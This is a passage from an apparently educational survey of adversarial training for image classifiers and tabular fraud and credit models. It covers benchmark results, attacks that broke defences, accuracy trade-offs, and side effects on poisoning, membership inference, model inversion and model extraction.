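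A defence can overfit to a fixed test, so Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. This has lowered the robust accuracy reported for some defences that researchers add to an adversarially trained model. Examples are MeanSparse (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and a 2021 method that adds a layer based on differential equations, called a neural ODE.

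| Add-on and benchmark | Original model | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, best model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the add-on seemed to help, but a better attack reduced the model's robust accuracy below that of the original model. The attacks on MeanSparse used the smooth-approximation trick from 2018. The attack on the neural ODE partly reused adversarial examples made for the original model. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the add-ons do harm, but there is no longer any evidence that they help.

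AutoAttack also doesn't measure how close it came to the worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this by running a large pool of attacks and keeping the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image. They then select combinations of attacks that need less computation but come close to the results of the whole pool. Of 13 defences tested, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 for ℓ2 changes and on up to 10 for ℓ∞ changes. The pool is a better benchmark than a single fixed test, but it can still miss a smaller change that no existing attack finds.

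One study found that robustness rankings depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Moving away from the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places. Someone choosing a model for a real system should therefore compare models at the budget relevant to that system, which may well differ from the leaderboard's.

### The record so far

As of April 2026, the main CIFAR-10 entries in RobustBench at ε = 8/255 include work by Mądry, Zhang, Bartoldson and their colleagues. They also include *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020), *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and *Robust Principles* (2023), a paper on network design by Peng and colleagues.

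| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the improvement came from data. In *Uncovering the Limits*, adding images to the training data raised the robust accuracy of the same type of network from 57.14% to 65.87%. The later entries in the table relied on generated images. Progress has slowed since 2020, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still lists the 2024 model first as of June 2026.

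Results are much worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the leading RobustBench entry in April 2026 dated from 2023 and had 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy at the same budget.

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual budget is 4/255, half as large. In May 2026 the leader was *MIMIR* (2023), with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. The runner-up had 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 that RobustBench uses to evaluate ImageNet models. *MIMIR* also reports adaptive attacks, including one aimed at a quantity that the method penalises during training. That attack did only slightly better than PGD. This result is only mildly reassuring, because most of the 13 broken defences had also passed their designers' own tests.

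### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of E. When the generated images are imperfect, B and E also depend on image quality.

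The researchers trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on five amounts of data from their best image generator. They used these 40 runs to estimate the main constants in their formula, and runs with three other generators to estimate the effect of image quality. The formula then accurately predicted losses for two generators they had not used to fit it. Based on the formula, the previous record-holder seemed too large for the amount of computation used to train it. They trained a network less than a third of that size with the same amount of computation, and the smaller network's robust accuracy was about a percentage point higher.

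The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. A second formula, which treats data quality in a more complicated way, gave a similar minimum loss (0.52 instead of 0.48).

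The estimate extends a curve roughly nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest model trained, and it applies to one family of networks and one training recipe. A more efficient method could follow a different curve. The estimate is still good evidence that the current method won't close the gap with any realistic amount of computation.

### When the attack changes the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why robustness might have a ceiling by examining the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the original images. On average, they were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images, even though the attack had targeted the network.

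The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most labellers gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

The true label of these images has changed or disappeared, so they are not proper adversarial examples. A model that kept the original label on all of them would be ignoring changes that matter. Excluding them raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. They account for a little over a quarter of its errors, and the other 1,902 errors are real.

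The study also roughly estimates human accuracy at 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau, assuming people would correctly label every attacked image that the model got right. The agreement is suggestive, but only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images, and the attacks were not designed to fool humans. GPT-4 would score 85.31% by the same calculation.

### The cost in clean accuracy

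Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The last column of the table covers only models for which Bunzel found a published result for the same architecture trained ordinarily.

| Benchmark and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below same architecture |
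|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The same-architecture column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models also differ in other ways. It is still approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, where training recipes differ, and the CIFAR-100 figure rests on only ten models. A larger sample would also need ordinary versions of the big networks typically used in adversarial training, but often nobody has published them.

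The averages include many old models, and the loss of accuracy has since shrunk. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the current leading robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary model that RobustBench uses for comparison. But the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data reaches 99.5%, so the robust leader makes about 12 times as many mistakes on clean images. For a company that rarely faces attacks, those extra mistakes could easily cost more than the attacks.

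Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling some natural changes. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and three robust ones on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, and the robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the types of image corruption in the collection that includes these fog images.

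### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some data no training method can avoid the trade-off. In their example, one strong feature points to the right label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many weak features are each only slightly better than a coin toss, but together they give the right label almost every time, so ordinary training relies on them. However, the attacker can make them all point the other way at once with a small change to each.

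Suppose a classifier gets 99% of clean inputs right. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must usually trust the weak features when the two disagree. An attacker who reverses the weak features creates exactly this kind of disagreement, and the classifier takes the wrong side. Tsipras and colleagues prove that

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is how often the strong feature is right and δ is the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attacker.

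The proof is sound but applies only to data built in this way, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs is unavoidable. One possible explanation for the loss is that robust models have too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018, for a simple statistical model, that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, and that the difference grows with the number of input features. If the same is true of photographs, more data should improve both robust and clean accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits*, the extra images that raised robust accuracy by almost 9 points also raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

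Another way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to combine two models. MixedNUTS (2024) mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than that of the leading single network, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. However, it has to run two large networks on every input.

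Researchers also report that recent training methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues weaken the training attacks on borderline images, which some earlier researchers had instead given more weight. They report improving both clean and robust accuracy on three image datasets, so at least part of the trade-off in standard training comes from the method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the more usual trade-off. Its add-on raised the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network by 4.99 points against a combination of attacks, but modestly lowered its clean accuracy. Given what happened to MeanSparse, an add-on like this needs testing with attacks designed for it.

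Human performance is some evidence that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people correctly classify 96.46% of valid attacked images. Still, some of the trade-off at a perturbation budget of 8/255 looks unavoidable, because changes of that size can turn one object into another, so any classifier must make some errors.

### Why adversarial examples persist

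Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why the problem has been so hard to solve. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If the manifold for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, every image, including every picture of a dog, lies close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

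To sample the set, they start from random noise and change the pixels until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the ratio can be at most 3,072.

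The ratio was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network's version of the same class. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network puts an enormous number of images in the class that no person would put there, a mismatch called exponential misalignment. Most of the samples look like noise. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's classes filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images.

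They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, and random noise was further from those classes. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, far above 10. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of roughly 80 to 140, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation is clear, but it does not establish a cause, for two reasons. First, if a network classifies random noise as a cat after only a slight change, the search stops close to where it started, and the samples keep the high dimension of the noise. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. Second, the distances are hard to connect to actual attacks. For the networks with the lowest-dimensional classes, the squared distance from noise to a class was about 600, while an ℓ∞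 limit of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3. Attacks within that limit still fool the best networks on more than a quarter of images. An attack only has to move a real image across the nearest decision boundary, which can be much closer than a region of high confidence.

There are other explanations, and Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too close to linear, but that makes it hard to explain why attacks with many small steps beat attacks with one large step. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see, much like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Several theorists have argued that adversarial examples are inevitable when inputs have very many dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues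 answer that the number of pixels is fixed, whereas training can change the dimension of a network's classes. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce this dimension, so that remedy is still untested.

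## Attacks that adversarial training does not stop

The leaderboard measures robust accuracy using attacks much like the ones used in training, with the same distance metric and usually the same perturbation budget, but a real attacker can use a different metric or budget.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and one other kind of change. Accuracy fell to 8.7% when the other option was to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. It fell to 16.4% when the other option was an ℓ1 change, where the limit applies to the total size of the changes to all colour values. That limit let the attacker push seven of an image's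 3,072 colour values from one extreme to the other.

The ℓ∞ training barely helped against rotations and shifts. Under those changes alone, the model got about 9% of images right, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary model. A model trained only against rotations and shifts got 0% right under the ℓ∞ attack.

A sticker on a road sign is closer to the ℓ1 case than to the ℓ∞ case because it changes a small part of the image by far more than 8/255. Training against faint changes therefore gives no particular reason to expect protection against it. Scionis and colleagues warn that models robust to changes spread across an image may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few pixels, which existing leaderboards do not test.

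Some robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, looked at 18 attacks that visibly alter an image, for example by changing its colours, blurring it or adding snow. Fine-tuning a model against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes made it more robust to most of these attacks, but fine-tuning against most of the visible attacks made it less robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. Before any fine-tuning, their ℓ∞-trained model averaged 35.9% accuracy under the visible attacks. That figure is a poor measure of how much protection carried over, because the researchers had adjusted the attacks' strength so that most would leave accuracy between 20% and 60%.

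Adversarial training can also fail against attacks slightly larger than the training budget. In the bank example, after one adversarial training step at ε = 0.2, the budget needed to get the sample payment through rose only from about 0.23 to just under 0.25, so a fraudster with a budget of 0.25 still succeeds.

### Why resisting one change can mean failing at another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Their example builds on one from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 weak features has an average value of 0.02 in the direction of the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Together the weak features predict the label correctly about 98% of the time.

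An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 lets the attacker reverse the lean of every weak feature while barely changing the strong one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 lets the attacker flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but reversing the weak ones would take a total change of 400. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the ℓ∞ attack but fails against the ℓ1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh show that every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, averaged over the two attacks, so none does better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

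A nearly identical theorem holds for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. A rotation moves the strong feature to an unknown position among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists rotation cannot rely on the strong feature.

### Training on several attacks at once

Real photographs are more forgiving than this example, so it is worth training against several attacks together. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing so. If x₁, …, xₙ are the versions of an image x that n different attacks produce, the maximum strategy trains on whichever version has the highest loss:

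min over θ of E[ max over k of L(f(xₖ), y) ]

The average strategy trains on all of them:

min over θ of E[ (1/n) · (L(f(x₁), y) + … + L(f(xₙ), y)) ]

The table shows accuracy when the attacker can use either of two attacks on each image. The last row shows the best accuracy possible if resisting one attack did not reduce accuracy against the other. This is the lower of the accuracies that two separately trained models reach.

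| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or rotation | Handwritten digits, ℓ∞ or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack only | 16.4% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average strategy | 59.4% | 65.2% | 82.9% |
| Maximum strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% | 91.4% |

Both strategies do much better than training against one attack, but they fall roughly 5 to 9 points short of the best possible result. The CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

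Training on three distances at once (ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2) failed differently on handwritten digits. The model seemed to resist gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are zero, and a small ℓ∞ change cannot lift them over the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient below the threshold is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Adversarial training can therefore produce the same hidden gradients that made other defences look better than they were.

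An attacker can also mix attacks, for example by rotating an image half as far and adding noise with half the budget. Mixtures of rotation and ℓ∞ noise reduced the accuracy of the maximum-strategy models from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This smaller effect would be expected if the model is close to linear near each image, because each unit of budget then lowers the score by a fixed amount and the attacker may as well use it all on whichever distance works better.

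### Choosing attacks during training

Both strategies run every attack on every batch, so the computation needed for training grows with the number of attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues wanted to train against 21 attacks, the 18 visible ones and three that use the standard distances, while running only one per batch. They treated choosing which attack to run as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them.

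Their program scores each attack on two things. One is how fast the loss under that attack has been falling on the recent occasions when training used it. The other is what happened to the losses under the other attacks. Suppose the loss under simulated fog falls from 2.0 to 1.8 between one fog batch and the next, and 4 of the 10 batches in between used an ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞ attack gets four tenths of the credit:

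0.4 × log(2.0 / 1.8) = 0.042

The program then picks the next attack at random, giving higher-scoring attacks better odds. A bonus for rarely used attacks ensures that none are dropped.

Ten epochs of this fine-tuning on a CIFAR-10 model already trained against ℓ∞ changes raised average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8% and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.3%. Fine-tuning took about 2,400 seconds, while the average strategy took about 47,200 seconds and reached 51.5%.

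But most of this gain doesn't seem to come from the bandit. Picking attacks at random with fixed odds took the same time and reached 51.4%, and the gap between the two methods was well within the variation between runs. The bandit's advantage was clearer on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where it reached 57.8% against 55.9% for random picking.

The figures are weighted averages over the 21 attacks, so they overstate how well the model would do against someone who tried every attack on each image. The model was also trained on the same 21 attacks, so the tests don't show how well it would withstand a new one.

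### Poisoning and backdoors

Adversarial training can weaken some poisoning attacks as a side effect. Suppose a poisoner shifts every training image by at most ε to make the model learn misleading patterns. A model that gives the right label everywhere within ε of the poisoned images also gets the originals right, because each original is within ε of its poisoned version. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) reports tests on six poisoning attacks meant to ruin a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training reduced the damage from all of them.

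Adversarial training may not completely undo the damage from poisoned training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), where the poisons are themselves adversarial examples, adversarial training worked better than the other defences but did not restore accuracy to the level of a model trained on clean data. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, even if nobody has poisoned the training data.

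The argument about originals within ε depends on the labels being right. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker also mislabels the image, so adversarial training teaches the model to give that wrong label to everything near the image. A visible trigger, such as a patch in the corner, is also too large a change for the usual training attacks to remove. *Better Safe Than Sorry* cites experiments by other researchers which suggest that adversarial training may even strengthen backdoors.

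Protecting a model from poisoning requires a defence designed for it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to this purpose and reports success against several poisoning attacks on image classifiers.

### Membership inference

Adversarial training can make it easier to find out whose data a model was trained on. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used a simple membership inference attack, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model gives its correct label a high enough probability. They tested it on an equal mix of training and test images, so random guessing would be right half the time.

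For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model the attack was right 57.4% of the time, and for a PGD-trained one 74.9%. It did slightly better, at 75.7%, when the attacker first altered each image with PGD and then looked at the probability. Song and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

which is 14.9% for the ordinary model and 51.3% for the PGD-trained one, about 3.5 times as much. The largest increase, 4.5 times, was on a small set of face photographs, with a defence that trains on provable worst-case bounds instead of attacks.

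Adversarial training makes the model fit a whole region around each training image, which gives every image more influence on the model. When Song and colleagues removed some training images and retrained, the robust model's confidence in its predictions for those images changed more than the ordinary model's did. Adversarially trained models also often fail to extend their robustness to new images. The PGD-trained model correctly classified 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, so an image that withstands an attack was probably in the training data.

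Training with a larger perturbation budget made the leak worse. The simple attack was right 64.5% of the time for a model trained at 2/255 and 69.4% for one trained at 4/255. On pictures of clothing, however, three defences based on provable bounds leaked less than ordinary training. The attack was right at most 52.7% of the time against these defences, compared with 57.1% for ordinary training. The models trained with these defences fitted even their training data poorly. This suggests that the leak comes from fitting the training images too closely, which often happens in robust training but doesn't have to.

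*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) criticises the simple attack because it mostly identifies easy, typical images, which are the least private ones. The paper uses a stronger attack called LiRA, in which the attacker trains many models, half with a given image and half without it, and checks which half the target model's confidence on that image resembles more. The paper measures success as the share of training images the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the images not used in training.

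| CIFAR-10 training method | Robust accuracy | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.9% | 10.6% |

This confirms that adversarially trained models leak more than ordinary ones, but greater robustness does not always mean more leakage. Adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs during training, produced the most robust model in the table, and that model leaked the least of the three robust ones. It also fitted the training data less closely, with 93.2% training accuracy against 99.2% for PGD.

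The risk in practice may be smaller than these numbers suggest. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that earlier tests often overstated LiRA's strength, for example by attacking overconfident models or by assuming that half the candidates were in the training data. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the PGD model's training data, the attack, which detects 23.8% of members, would correctly identify about 24 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly a third of the candidates it flagged would be false positives.

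Training can also reduce the leak. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) adds a penalty when the losses within a batch vary widely, which discourages the model from memorising unusual images. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, this cut the share of images identified from 20.3% to 12.4% and lowered clean and robust accuracy by about one point each. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67.2% to 64.7%. Combining PGD training on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any one record's influence, lowered clean accuracy far more, from 81.3% to 38.6%.

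### Reconstructing training data

In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face recognition model tries to reconstruct the face of a person in the training data. The attacker uses an image generator to search for faces that the model confidently assigns to that person. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes protection against this attack to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict a label but that people can't see. Adversarial training discourages a model from using those features, so it should make reconstruction easier.

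In standard tests, adversarially trained models leaked far less than this theory predicts. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that this was partly because the tests were weak. When they changed the attack's loss function and took larger steps, reconstructions improved for almost every model. The results also depended on which model judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the usual judge recognised the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained judge did so in 90.1% of the same faces. Neither judge is human, and the second may favour the kind of features that robust models use. The leak is probably larger than the usual tests indicate, but it is hard to say by how much.

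### Model extraction

There is less evidence on model extraction. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied models that read house numbers. They sent each model unrelated photographs, recorded the probabilities it returned and trained a copy on those. With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary model reached 57.2% accuracy, and copies of adversarially trained models reached between 59.4% and 65.4%. With 50,000 queries the difference nearly disappeared, with 84.3% for the copy of the ordinary model and 84.1% to 86.8% for the others. Adversarial training mainly reduced the number of queries the attacker needed. The copies of adversarially trained models also had some of the originals' robustness.

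Khaled and colleagues made their adversarial examples in advance and added them to the training data. Adversarial training usually creates new examples for every batch, and a model trained that way could be easier or harder to copy than theirs.

### What the owner may claim

The owner of an adversarially trained model may claim the result of a particular test. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, the claim would be that it still correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Like any robust accuracy measured by attack, this figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

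A bank could make a similar claim about its fraud model by naming the attack, giving the limits on a, b and c, and reporting the share of fraudulent test payments that the model still flagged. The claim would not cover a fraudster who switches phones, or new kinds of fraud missing from the test data. The bank would need separate tests to claim that its training data is clean or that its customers' records are private.

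## Adversarial training for tabular data, decision trees, malware and text

Fraud checks and credit decisions use tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. An attacker can change one pixel of an image without changing the others and still have an image, but changing the columns of a record independently often produces a record that could not exist.

Some columns take only a few values. A card can be a Visa or a Mastercard, but PGD moves every feature by small amounts and can return a card that is partly each. Other columns depend on one another. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, use loans from the company Lending Club, where the monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed, A, the monthly interest rate, r, and the number of months, t:

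instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months is about $332. A record that lists an instalment of $250 with the same amount, rate and term is impossible, and a simple check can reject it before it reaches the model.

The attacker also can't change some of the columns. A borrower can exaggerate his income or ask for a smaller loan, but he can't edit his record at a credit bureau.

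### Account age and the price of an attack

In the bank's formula, s = 2a − b + 0.5c + 0.3d, b is the age of the account. When the fraudster could shift a, b and c by up to ε each, he could lower the score by 3.5ε, and the sample payment with a score of 0.8 got through at an ε of about 0.23. If he can't alter b, he can only lower the score by

2ε + 0.5ε = 2.5ε

and he needs an ε of 0.8 / 2.5 = 0.32. (If the number of new payees can't go below zero, he needs 0.35.) The model is the same, but its margin of safety is about 40% larger because the assumption about the attacker is more realistic.

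The assumption also affects training. The adversarial training step worked through earlier let the attack raise b, the account age, which is impossible in practice. That step shrank the weight on b, one of the model's most reliable features, from −1 to −0.858. With b held fixed, the same step gives a weight of −0.957. The fraudulent payment scores about the same either way, but an honest customer's payment may not. A payment with a = 0.4, b = 0.9 and c = d = 0, from someone who has banked there for years, scores −0.1 under the original formula and goes through. After the step with b fixed it scores −0.03 and still goes through, but after the step that let b rise it scores 0.07 and the bank flags it.

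The changes a fraudster can make also cost him different amounts of money. Suppose that lowering a by 0.1 costs him €100 because he steals less, lowering c by 0.1 costs €20, and borrowing a phone that changes d from 0 to −1 costs €50. His cheapest way to bring the score to zero is to borrow the phone, drop the new payees and lower a by 0.2, which costs €290. If the model did not use d, he would have to lower a by 0.35, and the attack would cost €390. An ℓ∞ budget ignores these costs. It counts borrowing the phone as a change of size 1, far larger than any of the others, although it lowers the score most per euro.

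### Attacks that produce valid records

Zeng and colleagues measured how much these rules matter by attacking the same neural network in several ways. On the Lending Club data, they first ran an attack that ignored the rules and then discarded the invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, 2,071 valid attacks succeeded. When they also froze the columns a borrower can't change, the number rose to 2,832.3, probably because the attack could no longer break other rules in those columns.

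Anyone who ran only the first test would have thought the network almost perfectly safe. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) also compares attacks with and without such rules and finds that enforcing them adds little time, so there is little reason to leave them out.

On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online card payments, freezing columns had the opposite effect. Forcing each category to take a single value raised the number of valid attacks from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the columns outside the attacker's control cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on information the attacker could not change. A bank may therefore gain more robustness from its choice of features than from its training method.

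They also tested adversarial training against the attacks with frozen columns. Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare, so they used PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the bad cases above the good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of bad cases in the data.

| Data | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
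|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| IEEE-CIS card payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

Given that a fifth of the loans were bad, the ordinary network ranked them worse than chance under attack, and adversarial training undid the damage. The improvements on the card data are smaller, and each figure averages only three runs. Clipping extreme values before they reached the network, a common precaution, did not help on any of the three datasets. The attacks still allowed the same size of change to every unfrozen feature, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would measure changes by how much money they cost.

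### Neural networks for tabular data

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (2025) counts 18 studies that use adversarial training or a variant of it, more than for any other defence. The largest comparison is *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which covers more than 200 models. Its five datasets cover loans, phishing links, botnet traffic, malware and the survival of intensive-care patients, and each has rules that a valid record must obey. The attack combines a gradient method with a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising records. It can change a record by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, and it fails if the changed record breaks a rule.

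The table shows accuracy before and after adversarial training for five network designs, in per cent.

| Network | Loans, clean | Loans, attacked | Phishing, clean | Phishing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 |
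| STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 |

Several of these gains are large, and most came with no loss of clean accuracy, unlike the gains on photographs. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but two of the loan models collapsed. Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differed greatly under attack, so clean accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

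The gains may be partly overstated. The attacked figures cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links. The clean figures seem to as well, since a model could hardly score 0.0% if it were tested on both kinds of loan. A network that called every link phishing would therefore score 100% in both columns and be useless. TabNet's rise to 99.5% could come partly from flagging more inputs, so anyone choosing a model should also check its false alarm rate.

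Simonetto and colleagues also added artificial records to the training data. This helped most designs, but no single method of making the records was best in every case. One of the simplest methods, which mixes half the features of one record with half of another from the same class, was best in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. The extra records helped most against stronger attacks. At ten times the usual attack budget on the phishing data, TabNet's robust accuracy fell to 0% with adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% when artificial records were added.

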